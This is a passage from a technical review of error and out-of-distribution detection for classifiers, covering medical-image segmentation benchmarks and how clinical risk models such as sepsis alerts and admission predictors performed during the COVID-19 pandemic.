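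Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding problem that may have made softmax look worse in other studies. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds many values very close to 1 to exactly 1, so those cases tie and can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. Temperature scaling also reduces the rounding.

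### Whether detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs at all

Li and colleagues object to OOD detectors for a different reason from Guérin and colleagues. They argue that detectors built from a classifier don't reliably identify unusual inputs, partly because of feature collapse. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

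Even when a network has useful features, a detector may fail to identify which ones matter. When the researchers restricted the Mahalanobis score to the directions that best separated ImageNet from one unfamiliar collection, AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection worsened detection of others. An operator can't choose the right directions before the unfamiliar data arrive, which is a practical counterpart to the theoretical limits on learning OOD detection described earlier.

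Scores computed from the model's output also failed to flag many unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that passed 95% of the familiar images also passed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. For a language model trained on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, the share of unfamiliar inputs passed was above 90% on two other text collections. But one of them, SNLI, poses the same task as MultiNLI, so the model may have answered many of its questions correctly.

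Some of these findings matter less to an operator who wants to find errors. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when an ambiguous but familiar image gets a low confidence score, because the image isn't out of distribution. But Xia and Bouganis argue that, for routing, confusing an image the classifier is likely to get wrong with an unfamiliar one does no harm, since both should go to a reviewer. Unfamiliar images with high confidence are a problem under either view.

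### Combining confidence and novelty

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show why confidence alone can fail on a new class even if a network's probabilities are perfect for the classes it was trained on. Suppose an X-ray has a 90% chance of showing a new disease, a 9% chance of showing effusion and a 1% chance of showing pneumonia. A network trained only on effusion and pneumonia divides all the probability between those two in the same 9-to-1 ratio, so it reports effusion with 90% confidence.

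They then derived the best possible rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. It refers a case when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Bigl(1-\max_k p_k(x)\Bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The ratio measures how much more common an input like $x$ is among unfamiliar cases than among familiar ones. The weight $c_{\text{in}}$ penalises referring familiar cases, $c_{\text{out}}$ penalises accepting unfamiliar ones, and the remaining weight penalises errors in familiar cases. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

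With both weights at 0.1, the rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises with novelty. The threshold is 0.875 when the ratio is 0 and about 0.94 when it is 0.5. When the ratio exceeds 1, the system refers the case even at 100% confidence. Nobody knows the true ratio, so a real system has to use an existing novelty score instead.

Xia and Bouganis had earlier combined the two signals by multiplication, in a method called SIRC. For softmax confidence $S_1$ and a novelty score $S_2$ that is lower for unfamiliar images, it computes

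$$C = -(1-S_1)\bigl(1 + e^{-b(S_2-a)}\bigr)$$

They set $a$ three standard deviations below the average novelty score $S_2$ of familiar images, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. For a typical image, the second bracket is 1.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on confidence. When the novelty score is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is 8.4, and a confidence of 0.95 is treated like 0.60 on a typical image. But a confidence of 0.9999 is still treated like 0.999, so the method does little about the most confident errors. The novelty score would have to be about ten standard deviations below average for a confidence of 0.9999 to be treated like 0.9.

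The researchers trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine collections of new classes. The table's novelty score, the residual, measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. Each figure is the share of images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions.

| Images that should go to review | Softmax | Energy | Residual alone | Softmax and residual (SIRC) |
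|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes, wrong prediction | 52% | 70% | 96% | 52% |
| New classes, average of nine collections | 43% | 35% | 79% | 35% |
| Random noise | 57% | 29% | 21% | 11% |
| Colonoscopy images | 27% | 14% | 100% | 27% |
| New classes similar to the familiar ones | 60% | 69% | 97% | 60% |

Energy was better than softmax at recognising most new classes but worse at finding ordinary errors, a weakness that a test of OOD detection alone would not have shown. SIRC accepted fewer of the new-class images on average and no more of the ordinary errors. But much of this improvement came from images of noise and textures, and there was none on new classes similar to the familiar ones. About half of the ordinary errors still went unreviewed.

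Narasimhan and colleagues got larger gains with their additive rule, but the gains depended on which novelty score it used. For an ImageNet classifier, the rule beat softmax on five of eight unfamiliar collections when it used the residual, but was worse than softmax on all eight when it used the total size of the features. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the same feature-size score beat softmax on every collection. An operator who chose a novelty score because it worked well for one classifier could make referral worse for another.

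These tests also favoured novelty scores, because half the test images were unfamiliar and accepting one counted three times as heavily as an ordinary error. The gain would be smaller in a service where unfamiliar cases are rare. Li and colleagues also tried adding softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance together. The sum helped some models recognise textures but had no clear advantage on two other collections.

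Another way to cover both kinds of error is to change the classifier's output. Corbière proposed KLoS, a score for networks that output a distribution over class probabilities instead of one probability per label. Such a network can distinguish strong evidence for two competing labels from a lack of evidence for any label, and KLoS is meant to assign low confidence in both cases.

Researchers were still comparing combined scores with plain confidence in 2026. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tests softmax confidence combined with a simple feature distance on a small set of images without a distribution shift, so it can only show whether the combination helps with ordinary errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study on environmental data, compares raw confidence, calibrated confidence and an error estimate built from several signals. Its setting resembles a working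 service, with separate costs for missed cases, false alarms and reviews, and a fixed fallback for inputs outside the range of the training data.

A more elaborate rule doesn't always help on text either. In the study of clinical trial reports, Li trained a rule to decide which questions to pass to the larger model. The rule made no detectable difference at any referral rate compared with passing on the least confident answers, and the 95% intervals ruled out an accuracy gain above 0.41 percentage points. There were few questions that only one of the two models got right, so the rule had few examples to learn from.

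## Out-of-distribution detectors tested on medical images

Most of the detector tests described so far used everyday photographs. Some of the most favourable results on medical images come from tests on CT scans of COVID-19 patients. A distance score flagged nearly all the scans from two new collections, while softmax confidence failed to flag most of them.

### A distance score for COVID-19 scans

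González and colleagues worked with a network that outlines damaged lung tissue instead of choosing a label for the whole scan. For every voxel, a small block of the three-dimensional image, it decides whether the voxel belongs to a lesion. The Dice score measures the quality of an outline by comparing the network's voxels $A$ with a radiologist's voxels $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

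If the network marks 100 voxels, the radiologist marks 150 and they share 75, the Dice score is 0.6. The researchers called any outline scoring below 0.6 poor, because it gives a misleading picture of how far the infection has spread. A poor outline that nobody reviews is a silent failure. Even trained radiologists may not see at once that the network has marked the wrong regions, because COVID-19 lesions are scattered.

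The researchers trained the network on 160 scans from a public competition, which had gathered them from several centres and countries, and kept another 39 for testing. They then scored each new scan in four steps:

1. They cut the scan into overlapping patches and took the network's features from the middle of the network, where it has compressed the image most.
2. They averaged neighbouring features until fewer than 10,000 numbers remained for each patch.
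3. They calculated the Mahalanobis distance from each patch to the training patches, using a single average because there are no classes.
4. They combined the patch distances into one number for the scan.

The threshold accepted 95% of the training scans. The method needs no change to the network and no examples of unfamiliar scans.

The team tested four kinds of shift. The first used 70 scans from two other public collections, Mosmed and Radiopaedia. For the second, they altered the 39 test scans by adding artefacts such as blur and noise or by changing the size, angle and position of the body. The third used an in-house collection of 50 patients with COVID-19 and 50 others, nearly all with different lung conditions. The fourth used abdominal scans from studies of the spleen and colon, which the network might receive if someone sent it the wrong file.

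The table gives the share of shifted scans accepted under each score. The augmentation score measured how much the network's outlines varied across flipped copies of the same scan.

| Shifted scans | Softmax | Energy | Dropout | Augmentation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other public collections | 84% | 90% | 79% | 77% | 4% |
| Added artefacts | 94% | 92% | 100% | 87% | 45% |
| Changed size, angle or position | 89% | 53% | 99% | 72% | 24% |
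| In-house, COVID-19 | 42% | 86% | 58% | 32% | 14% |
| In-house, other conditions | 62% | 100% | 90% | 28% | 18% |
| Spleen | 85% | 93% | 68% | 29% | 7% |
| Colon | 81% | 100% | 66% | 37% | 0% |

The distance score accepted only 3 of the 70 scans from other public collections, while softmax accepted about 59. Softmax did better on the abdominal scans than the table suggests. Its AUROC was 0.89 for both organs, so it usually gave these scans lower confidence than familiar ones, but the threshold derived from the training scans was too lenient to reject them.

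The in-house results are harder to interpret. The distance score flagged 82% of the patients with other conditions, but it also flagged 86% of the COVID-19 patients from the same collection, although the network outlined their lesions much better. The score was probably detecting something the two groups shared, such as the scanners, rather than detecting new diseases.

### How many poor outlines got through

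The team had published a first version of the method a year earlier, in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2021). They tested it on 120 shifted scans from the two public collections and the in-house COVID-19 patients. The distance score accepted six, all with a Dice score above 0.6, so it let through no poor outlines of shifted scans. Dropout accepted 22 and softmax 70. Among all accepted scans, including familiar ones, the average Dice score was 0.74 with the distance score, 0.61 with dropout and 0.58 with softmax. The researchers had set the thresholds on only four validation scans, so a different four might have given noticeably different counts.

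In the larger study, the distance score again flagged the poorly outlined scans from the public collections. It did less well on altered scans, accepting several poor outlines, mostly of scans with light artefacts. González and colleagues don't give a total. The score also missed familiar scans that the network had outlined badly, for instance because the lesions were unusually small.

This safety came with unnecessary referrals. Many of the flagged scans had good outlines, including one from Radiopaedia in which the network had found every lesion. The reported error rates also imply that the score rejected about 5 of the 39 familiar test scans, rather than the 2 expected with a 95% threshold. This is probably because the researchers used the same training scans to fit the distances and set the threshold, and a network's features usually fit its training data more closely than new data.

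The problem became severe with a different network, HighResNet. The best version of the distance score accepted no scans from the other collections, but it also rejected about 29 of the 39 familiar ones. Performance also depended on the layer used. In the original network, features from the middle gave an AUROC of 0.96 on the public collections, while features from the last block gave 0.50, no better than chance. An operator without shifted scans would have had trouble finding out which layer to use.

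The distance score was not always much better than simpler scores. On MRI scans of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, the distance score and softmax confidence both separated familiar scans from shifted ones perfectly. On prostate scans, the distance score was again perfect, while softmax confidence accepted 82% of the shifted scans and dropout accepted 2%.

### Unfamiliar scans and poor outlines

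Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested how well the same distance score picks out the worst outlines for review, which is the task that matters for routing. They followed the earlier COVID-19 set-up, with 160 training scans, 39 familiar test scans and 70 test scans from the two other public collections. They also added four more tasks with three-dimensional scans.

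Their preferred confidence score measures how closely the networks in an ensemble agree, so it doesn't require a radiologist's outline. Five separately trained networks outline the same scan, software calculates the Dice score between each of the ten pairs of outlines, and the average is the confidence score. With only three networks, pairs that scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 would give a confidence of 0.6.

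An outline is rarely completely right or wrong, so the researchers replaced the error rate with 1 minus the Dice score. An AURC of 24% means that the accepted outlines have a Dice score of 0.76, averaged over all coverage levels. In the table, "average uncertainty" is the uncertainty of the softmax probabilities, averaged over every voxel in the scan.

| Task | Shift in the test scans | One network, average uncertainty | One network, distance | Ensemble, average uncertainty | Ensemble, disagreement between outlines |
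|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 lesions | New institutions | 36.5% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Brain tumour | More low-grade tumours | 20.1% | 15.3% | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| Heart | New scanner makers | 14.8% | 15.0% | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| Prostate | New institutions | 27.3% | 33.7% | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Kidney tumour | None | 16.1% | 15.1% | 14.3% | 8.4% |

Disagreement between outlines gave the lowest AURC on every task. The ensemble produced slightly better outlines than a single network, which lowers AURC whichever score is used. But the last two columns use the same outlines, so the drop in AURC from 33.1% to 24.0% on COVID-19 scans comes entirely from ordering the scans better.

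Averaging uncertainty over voxels works badly because networks are usually uncertain along the edge of a lesion, and a large lesion has a long edge. Suppose a network outlines one large lesion well but is uncertain about 20,000 voxels along its border. In another scan, it finds only half of a small lesion and is uncertain about 1,000 voxels. If the scans are the same size, the good outline has the higher average uncertainty and goes to review first. Measuring disagreement between outlines with the Dice score avoids much of this problem because the score accounts for lesion size.

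The same fault may have weakened the alternatives tested in the earlier study. González and colleagues averaged the variation between dropout runs over all voxels. When Zenk and colleagues averaged dropout's uncertainty in a similar way, AURC on the COVID-19 scans was 36.3%. Comparing the outlines from the dropout runs instead lowered it to 25.1%, better than the distance score's 28.5%. This version needs only one trained network, so a hospital could use it if training five would cost too much.

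The two studies are consistent. On COVID-19 scans, both found the distance score better than averaged softmax uncertainty. Zenk and colleagues also found that the distance score was the best at recognising shifted scans on most datasets. It lost its lead only when they measured how well it found poor outlines.

The prostate results show the difference most clearly. The distance score detected shifted prostate scans perfectly in the first study but had the worst AURC of the four methods in the second, which used a similar collection. Of the 92 test scans in the second study, 86 came from institutions that were not in the training data. Recognising all 86 as unfamiliar would give almost no information about which of them had poor outlines. A hospital that installs a network developed elsewhere has much the same problem, because all its scans come from a source that is new to the network. A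 detector that works as designed may send nearly all of them to a radiologist, including the many that the network has outlined well.

Zenk and colleagues suspect that the annotators of the Mosmed scans followed slightly different conventions from those in the competition, so some of the COVID-19 outlines may count as poor because of a lower Dice score even where the network found most of the lesions. When the researchers measured the quality of outlines by the distance between their borders instead of by overlap, the Mahalanobis score sometimes ranked first on the COVID-19 data.

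Like other ensembles, this one does not detect mistakes that all its networks share. In one kidney scan, all five networks marked masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney that wasn't part of the task, so the ensemble's confidence was high. That dataset had no deliberate shift, so a detector of unfamiliar scans would have been unlikely to flag the case either.

### Diseases missing from the training data

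An unfamiliar disease can be much harder to detect than an unfamiliar hospital, because most of the image may look normal. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) first compared detectors on everyday images, again with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. They then compared them on chest X-rays from CheXpert.

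In the first X-ray test, the network had learned to tell an enlarged heart from pneumothorax, and the unfamiliar films showed fractures. In the second, it had learned to tell lung opacity (an area that looks abnormally white) from pleural effusion, and the unfamiliar films showed fractures or pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Detector | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
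|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four detectors on everyday images but the worst on films with fractures. A plot of the X-ray network's features suggested that distance couldn't separate the films with fractures from the familiar films because the two groups overlapped heavily, as happens in feature collapse. The researchers had first suspected that the network had too many features, about 400,000 compared with 41,000 in the other network, but pooling them into smaller sets lowered AUROC further, from 0.60 to about 0.55.

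In the second X-ray test, softmax and the ensemble did worse than chance, so they tended to be slightly more confident about the unfamiliar films than about the familiar ones. Pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as an opacity, and "lung opacity" was one of the network's two labels. The network may therefore have recognised the opacity even though the disease was unfamiliar, and that label would not be entirely wrong.

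ODIN was the exception. It makes a small change to every pixel before it reads the confidence score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x)\right)$$

ODIN raises or lowers each pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the model's confidence (its largest class probability). The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives that direction. The method assumes that confidence rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN then applies a high softmax temperature, but the pixel changes accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Without them, AUROC on the second X-ray test was only 0.444.

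At the normal temperature of 1, every prediction on the altered images had very high confidence. The order of the confidence scores was still informative, so AUROC was good, but a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted every prediction. At the temperature of 1,000 used for everyday photographs, the network was underconfident. A temperature of 5 restored reasonable calibration. A hospital that used ODIN would therefore have to replace the threshold it had set for ordinary confidence scores.

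The network misclassified 24% of the 6,000 familiar films in the second X-ray test, so even a perfect detector of new diseases would have missed about 1,450 errors. Both tests also used films from a single collection, so they don't show whether ODIN would keep its advantage if the hospital and the disease both changed.

More recent work also casts doubt on feature-based detectors. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compares 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, using medical and industrial images and three network designs. When the researchers varied the colour of artefacts in the images, feature-based detectors lost more performance than confidence-based ones. Hospital records don't usually mention such artefacts, so an operator has to look for them in the image itself. A detector that finds an artefact of one colour in a test may miss the same artefact in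 another colour, so a single successful test is weak evidence.

### When every image looks ordinary

A detector that examines images one at a time cannot be expected to notice a change in the proportions of familiar kinds of patients. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, give the example of an algorithm trained on people of all ages and then used mainly for elderly patients. Because the training data included elderly patients, none of the new images is unusual on its own.

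As in the earlier example with two scanners, errors increase if the network is less accurate for the group that has become more common. Suppose a hospital tests a network on retinal photographs, 80% from a newer camera and 20% from an older one. The network correctly classifies 95% of the newer camera's photographs and 80% of the older camera's, so its overall accuracy is 92%. A clinic that owns only the older camera will get 20 errors per 100 photographs instead of 8, although each photograph resembles many in the original test. If the detector accepts 95% of familiar photographs from either camera, it will also accept 95% of the clinic's.

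A comparison of whole groups of images can reveal the change. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, describe three ways to do this. In one, the operator trains a second network to tell images from the original test apart from images in current use. If the two sets contain the same mix of patients, this is impossible. The operator then runs the second network on $m$ held-out images from each set and compares its average outputs $f$:

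$$t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} f(y_i)$$

The $x_i$ are original images and the $y_i$ are current ones. To judge whether $t$ is larger than chance would produce, the operator pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates $t$ each time. If fewer than 5% of the values from random splits are as large as the real one, the mix has probably changed.

Another method measures the distance between the two groups' feature distributions. The simplest method uses only the softmax outputs of the network already in use. For each label, it finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. Three labels require three comparisons, so the significance level for each is lowered to 0.05/3, or about 0.017. A hospital that logs the network's probabilities could run this test without training anything new.

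None of these methods requires correct labels for current images. Koch and colleagues tested them on handwritten digits, tissue slides and retinal photographs, and found that network accuracy differed between subgroups of medical images. They concluded that the method that uses a second network could be particularly useful for monitoring medical devices after they go on sale.

These tests need enough images to distinguish a real change from chance. In the camera example, suppose the older camera's share rises from 20% to 40% and a test can tell the two cameras apart perfectly. With 25 photographs from each period, the difference would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100 from each, it would be about 3.2. A real test would need more photographs because it first has to learn what distinguishes the cameras. While the images accumulate, predictions take effect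 as usual.

The clinic also can't tell from an alarm whether accuracy has risen or fallen. If it replaced its older camera with the newer one, the mix would change just as much, but accuracy would rise to 95%. The test compares groups, so it can't pick out individual wrong predictions for a reviewer.

### Matching the detector to the change

Distance detectors are best suited to scans of the wrong body part. Every such scan should be rejected, so it doesn't matter that the detector can't separate good predictions from bad ones. The distance score adds little computation, and it flagged nearly all the abdominal scans in the COVID-19 study.

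A new scanner or hospital is different, because the network may still handle most of the images correctly. If a distance detector suddenly flags most of a day's scans, that justifies checking the network on local cases before relying on it, but not asking radiologists to redo every scan indefinitely. In the meantime, there is better evidence for using disagreement between outlines than distance to choose which scans to review, at least for networks that draw outlines.

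The evidence doesn't support relying on any of these detectors to flag a new disease. The distance score for COVID-19 scans flagged familiar and unfamiliar diseases from the same collection about equally often, and it was close to chance on the chest X-rays. ODIN's results are promising, but a hospital would need to test the detector on its own images, with several diseases held back from training, before relying on it.

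When the patient mix changes, an operator has to compare groups of images and then check labelled cases from the groups that have become more common. If the detector's threshold for individual images were lowered, it would mostly refer more ordinary cases and would not be especially likely to catch the errors.

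## The COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment

In early 2020, hospitals experienced several kinds of distribution shift within weeks. Models trained before the pandemic kept producing scores, which researchers could later compare with patient outcomes. Because so much changed at once, the separate effects are hard to tell apart. Most of the studies also measured how often a model was wrong without measuring its confidence in those errors.

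### What changed within weeks

The mix of patients changed first. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) report in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* that emergency attendances in the UK's National Health Service fell by 57% in April 2020. At Southampton General Hospital, which they studied, fewer people walked in with wounds and head injuries and the average patient was older, both of which are covariate shift. A larger share of patients also needed a hospital bed, which is prevalence shift for a model that predicts admission.

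COVID-19 was a new class only for models that diagnose disease. A model that predicts admission still had to predict whether a patient would be admitted or not, but the new disease changed its inputs. At first, Southampton's hospital records had no category for COVID-19, so staff often entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". When the hospital added the category, a model trained earlier could only treat it as missing information.

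Clinical practice also changed. Staff in Southampton recorded vital signs for more patients because they used these measurements to assess COVID-19 risk. If a crowded hospital also sent home patients it would have admitted in 2019, the correct label for the same record changed, a change known as concept shift. Outside hospitals, people stopped travelling and shopped more online, so models of consumer behaviour also received data unlike their training data.

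### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The best-known hospital failure of this period was an excess of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. This widely used program scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, using an alert threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

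| Time relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer low-risk patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

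The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses had reported too many of them. Staff noticed the problem without anyone checking the model's accuracy, because they had to attend to every alert. If the pandemic had lowered the scores instead, nurses would have received fewer alerts in hospitals that already had fewer patients, and the drop could easily have seemed normal.

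Wong and colleagues found a heavier workload but did not evaluate accuracy, so their study does not show that accuracy fell, calibration worsened or confident errors occurred. Many of the extra alerts may have identified seriously ill patients, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even a correct alert could have been of limited use, because hospitals had mostly designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

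### A risk score that flags a fixed share of patients

A system that always flags the same share of patients can't overwhelm its users this way. The US Veterans Health Administration uses such a system, the Care Assessment Needs score, to estimate the chance that a veteran will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The score comes from a logistic regression trained on records from 2016. It is reported as a percentile rank, so a threshold at the 90th percentile always flags about 10% of veterans.

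*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from December 2019 with scores from December 2020 and checked each set against outcomes measured the following March.

| | December 2019 scores | December 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 5,594,791 | 5,489,029 |
| Flagged as high risk | 10% | 10% |
| Hospitalised or died | 3.13% | 2.97% |
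| Share of those cases that the score had flagged | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| Share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died | 15.7% | 14.3% |

The score would have flagged about 3,500 more of the veterans who were later hospitalised or died if it had kept its earlier sensitivity. The published 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.9 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so it includes zero. But the researchers calculated it from samples of one million veterans instead of the full population, which made it too wide. With about 175,000 cases in the first period and 163,000 in the second, sampling error would account for a difference of only about 0.3 points.

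The fall in sensitivity is therefore probably real but small. The number of missed cases declined slightly, from about 87,000 to 85,000, because fewer veterans were hospitalised or died. Lower prevalence also explains almost all of the study's main finding, a drop in precision from 18.3% to 14.3% since 2016. If the score had continued to catch the same share of cases as in 2016, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced precision to 14.4%.

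The list of high-risk veterans was as long as before, so staff who used it would have had little reason to suspect any change. These results show slightly lower accuracy at a fixed threshold, but they don't establish whether the model was more confident about the cases it missed.

### Emergency admissions in Southampton

Duckworth and colleagues trained a model to predict, soon after a patient arrived, whether the emergency department would admit or discharge them. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees added in sequence so that each corrects some of the earlier errors. Its inputs included age, mode of arrival, main complaint, vital signs and past conditions. The researchers trained it on 40,309 attendances and tested it on 37,367 later attendances before the pandemic and 4,726 during it.

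The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. The decline was statistically significant over the whole pandemic period but not in the first few weeks, even though the mix of patients had already changed by then. When the researchers set the model to identify 75% of admitted patients in both periods, it wrongly predicted admission for more of the discharged patients during the pandemic.

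Average precision, a measure based on how many of the predicted admissions were right, rose at the same time because a larger share of patients needed admission, not because the model had improved. The invented figures below show how such a change can affect both kinds of prediction.

| | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need admission | 30% | 50% |
| Those patients whom the model identifies | 75% | 75% |
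| Other patients whom it wrongly expects to be admitted | 20% | 25% |
| "Admit" predictions that are right | 62% | 75% |
| "Discharge" predictions that are wrong | 12% | 25% |

A hospital that checked only the "admit" predictions would conclude that the model had become more reliable, even though the error rate among "discharge" predictions had doubled. If the hospital automatically gave those "discharge" patients low priority, the additional errors would be silent failures. The real study reports lower accuracy but doesn't measure calibration or the confidence of individual errors, so it can't show how many patients would have been affected.

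Even without a pandemic, a model left in use for years can lose more than the 0.03 in AUROC that this one lost in the first wave. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) trained models on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019, before the pandemic. For sepsis, AUROC fell by 0.090. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, this meant about one additional missed case. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

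Duckworth and colleagues also looked for a warning that doesn't require knowing patients' outcomes. They used SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction, and tracked their weekly averages. The contribution of respiration rate peaked in December 2019, during the flu season, and again in March 2020. An operator who saw such a peak would know that the model was relying on different information, but not whether its predictions had become worse.

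### Deaths after surgery in Munich

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) compared gradient-boosted trees with a neural network for predicting deaths among surgical patients at a university hospital in Munich. The models used information available before the operation. During the first wave, the hospital postponed planned operations, and the share of emergency cases rose from 18% to 23%. The death rate changed little, from 0.8% to 1.0%.

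The researchers trained one version of each model on data from before the pandemic and another on data that also included the first wave. The table gives AUROC.

| Model and training data | Before the pandemic | First wave | June–September 2020 | Second wave | After the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, before the pandemic | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Trees, including first wave | – | – | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
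| Neural network, before the pandemic | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| Neural network, including first wave | – | – | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.884 |

The original tree model lost accuracy in the first wave and then largely recovered without retraining. The loss looks worse when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.144 to 0.074 and returned to 0.150 by the summer. This area is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, and a random ranking would score about 0.01.

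At the threshold the researchers chose for the tree model, false alarms rose from 7.3 per 100 survivors before the pandemic to 10.6 in the first wave. The model identified 17 of the 22 patients who died in the first wave, or 77%, compared with 72% before the pandemic. With so few deaths, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 92%, so the study can't establish whether the model missed a larger share of the patients who died. The study also reports no calibration measure.

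Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because the model may learn from conditions that soon disappear. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, yet both retrained models were already less accurate on held-out patients from their own training period. AUROC was 0.923 for the trees and 0.877 for the neural network, compared with 0.951 and 0.942 for the originals. The researchers had also split the data again and repeated the tuning, which may have produced worse models regardless of the pandemic data.

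The test sets may not have been the same either. The retrained tree model's reported sensitivity in June–September 2020 was 46% (interval 19% to 75%). These figures correspond to 6 of 13 deaths, but the hospital recorded 61 deaths in that period. The large drop just after retraining may therefore depend on very few patients. In the second wave, the two tree models performed almost equally well.

Regardless of this result, the researchers recommend running the old and new models side by side for a while and comparing them. If the change turns out to be temporary, the hospital can return to the old model.

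### Models that held up

Some models' performance changed little during the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them on later records, up to 2021. AUROC didn't differ significantly between years for any condition at either hospital. For sepsis at the specialist heart and diabetes hospital, it was 0.974 in 2019 and 0.981 in 2020.

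The researchers also found no surge in alerts during the pandemic, but their yearly figures could hide a short one. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert was 11.9% in 2018, 13.1% in 2019 and 14.7% in 2020. The 2020 rise continues the existing trend, but it is also about what would happen if the alert rate had doubled for six weeks and otherwise stayed at its 2019 level. The specialist hospital's rate stayed close to 12.5% throughout.

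This study measured calibration and found some shifts for sepsis and delirium but none for kidney injury. At the community hospital, predicted and observed risks diverged mainly at higher probabilities. This had little effect on alerts because a predicted risk of only about 2.7% was enough to trigger a sepsis alert. Statistical tests found no significant change in the models' usefulness for deciding whom to alert. However, a system that acted without review only above a probability of 90% would depend on the range where calibration had changed.

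The pandemic may not have caused these changes in calibration. The sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes that hospitals assigned at discharge, while the kidney-injury labels came from clinical criteria based on laboratory values. Coding habits change more easily than such criteria, so the labels may have changed while the models' predictions stayed similar.

### A chest X-ray classifier meets COVID-19

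A chest X-ray classifier from before the pandemic offers a more direct test of a model's confidence on an unfamiliar disease. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) followed such a classifier through the first wave at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier covered 14 findings, and the full dataset contained 239,235 X-rays from 2016 to 2020.

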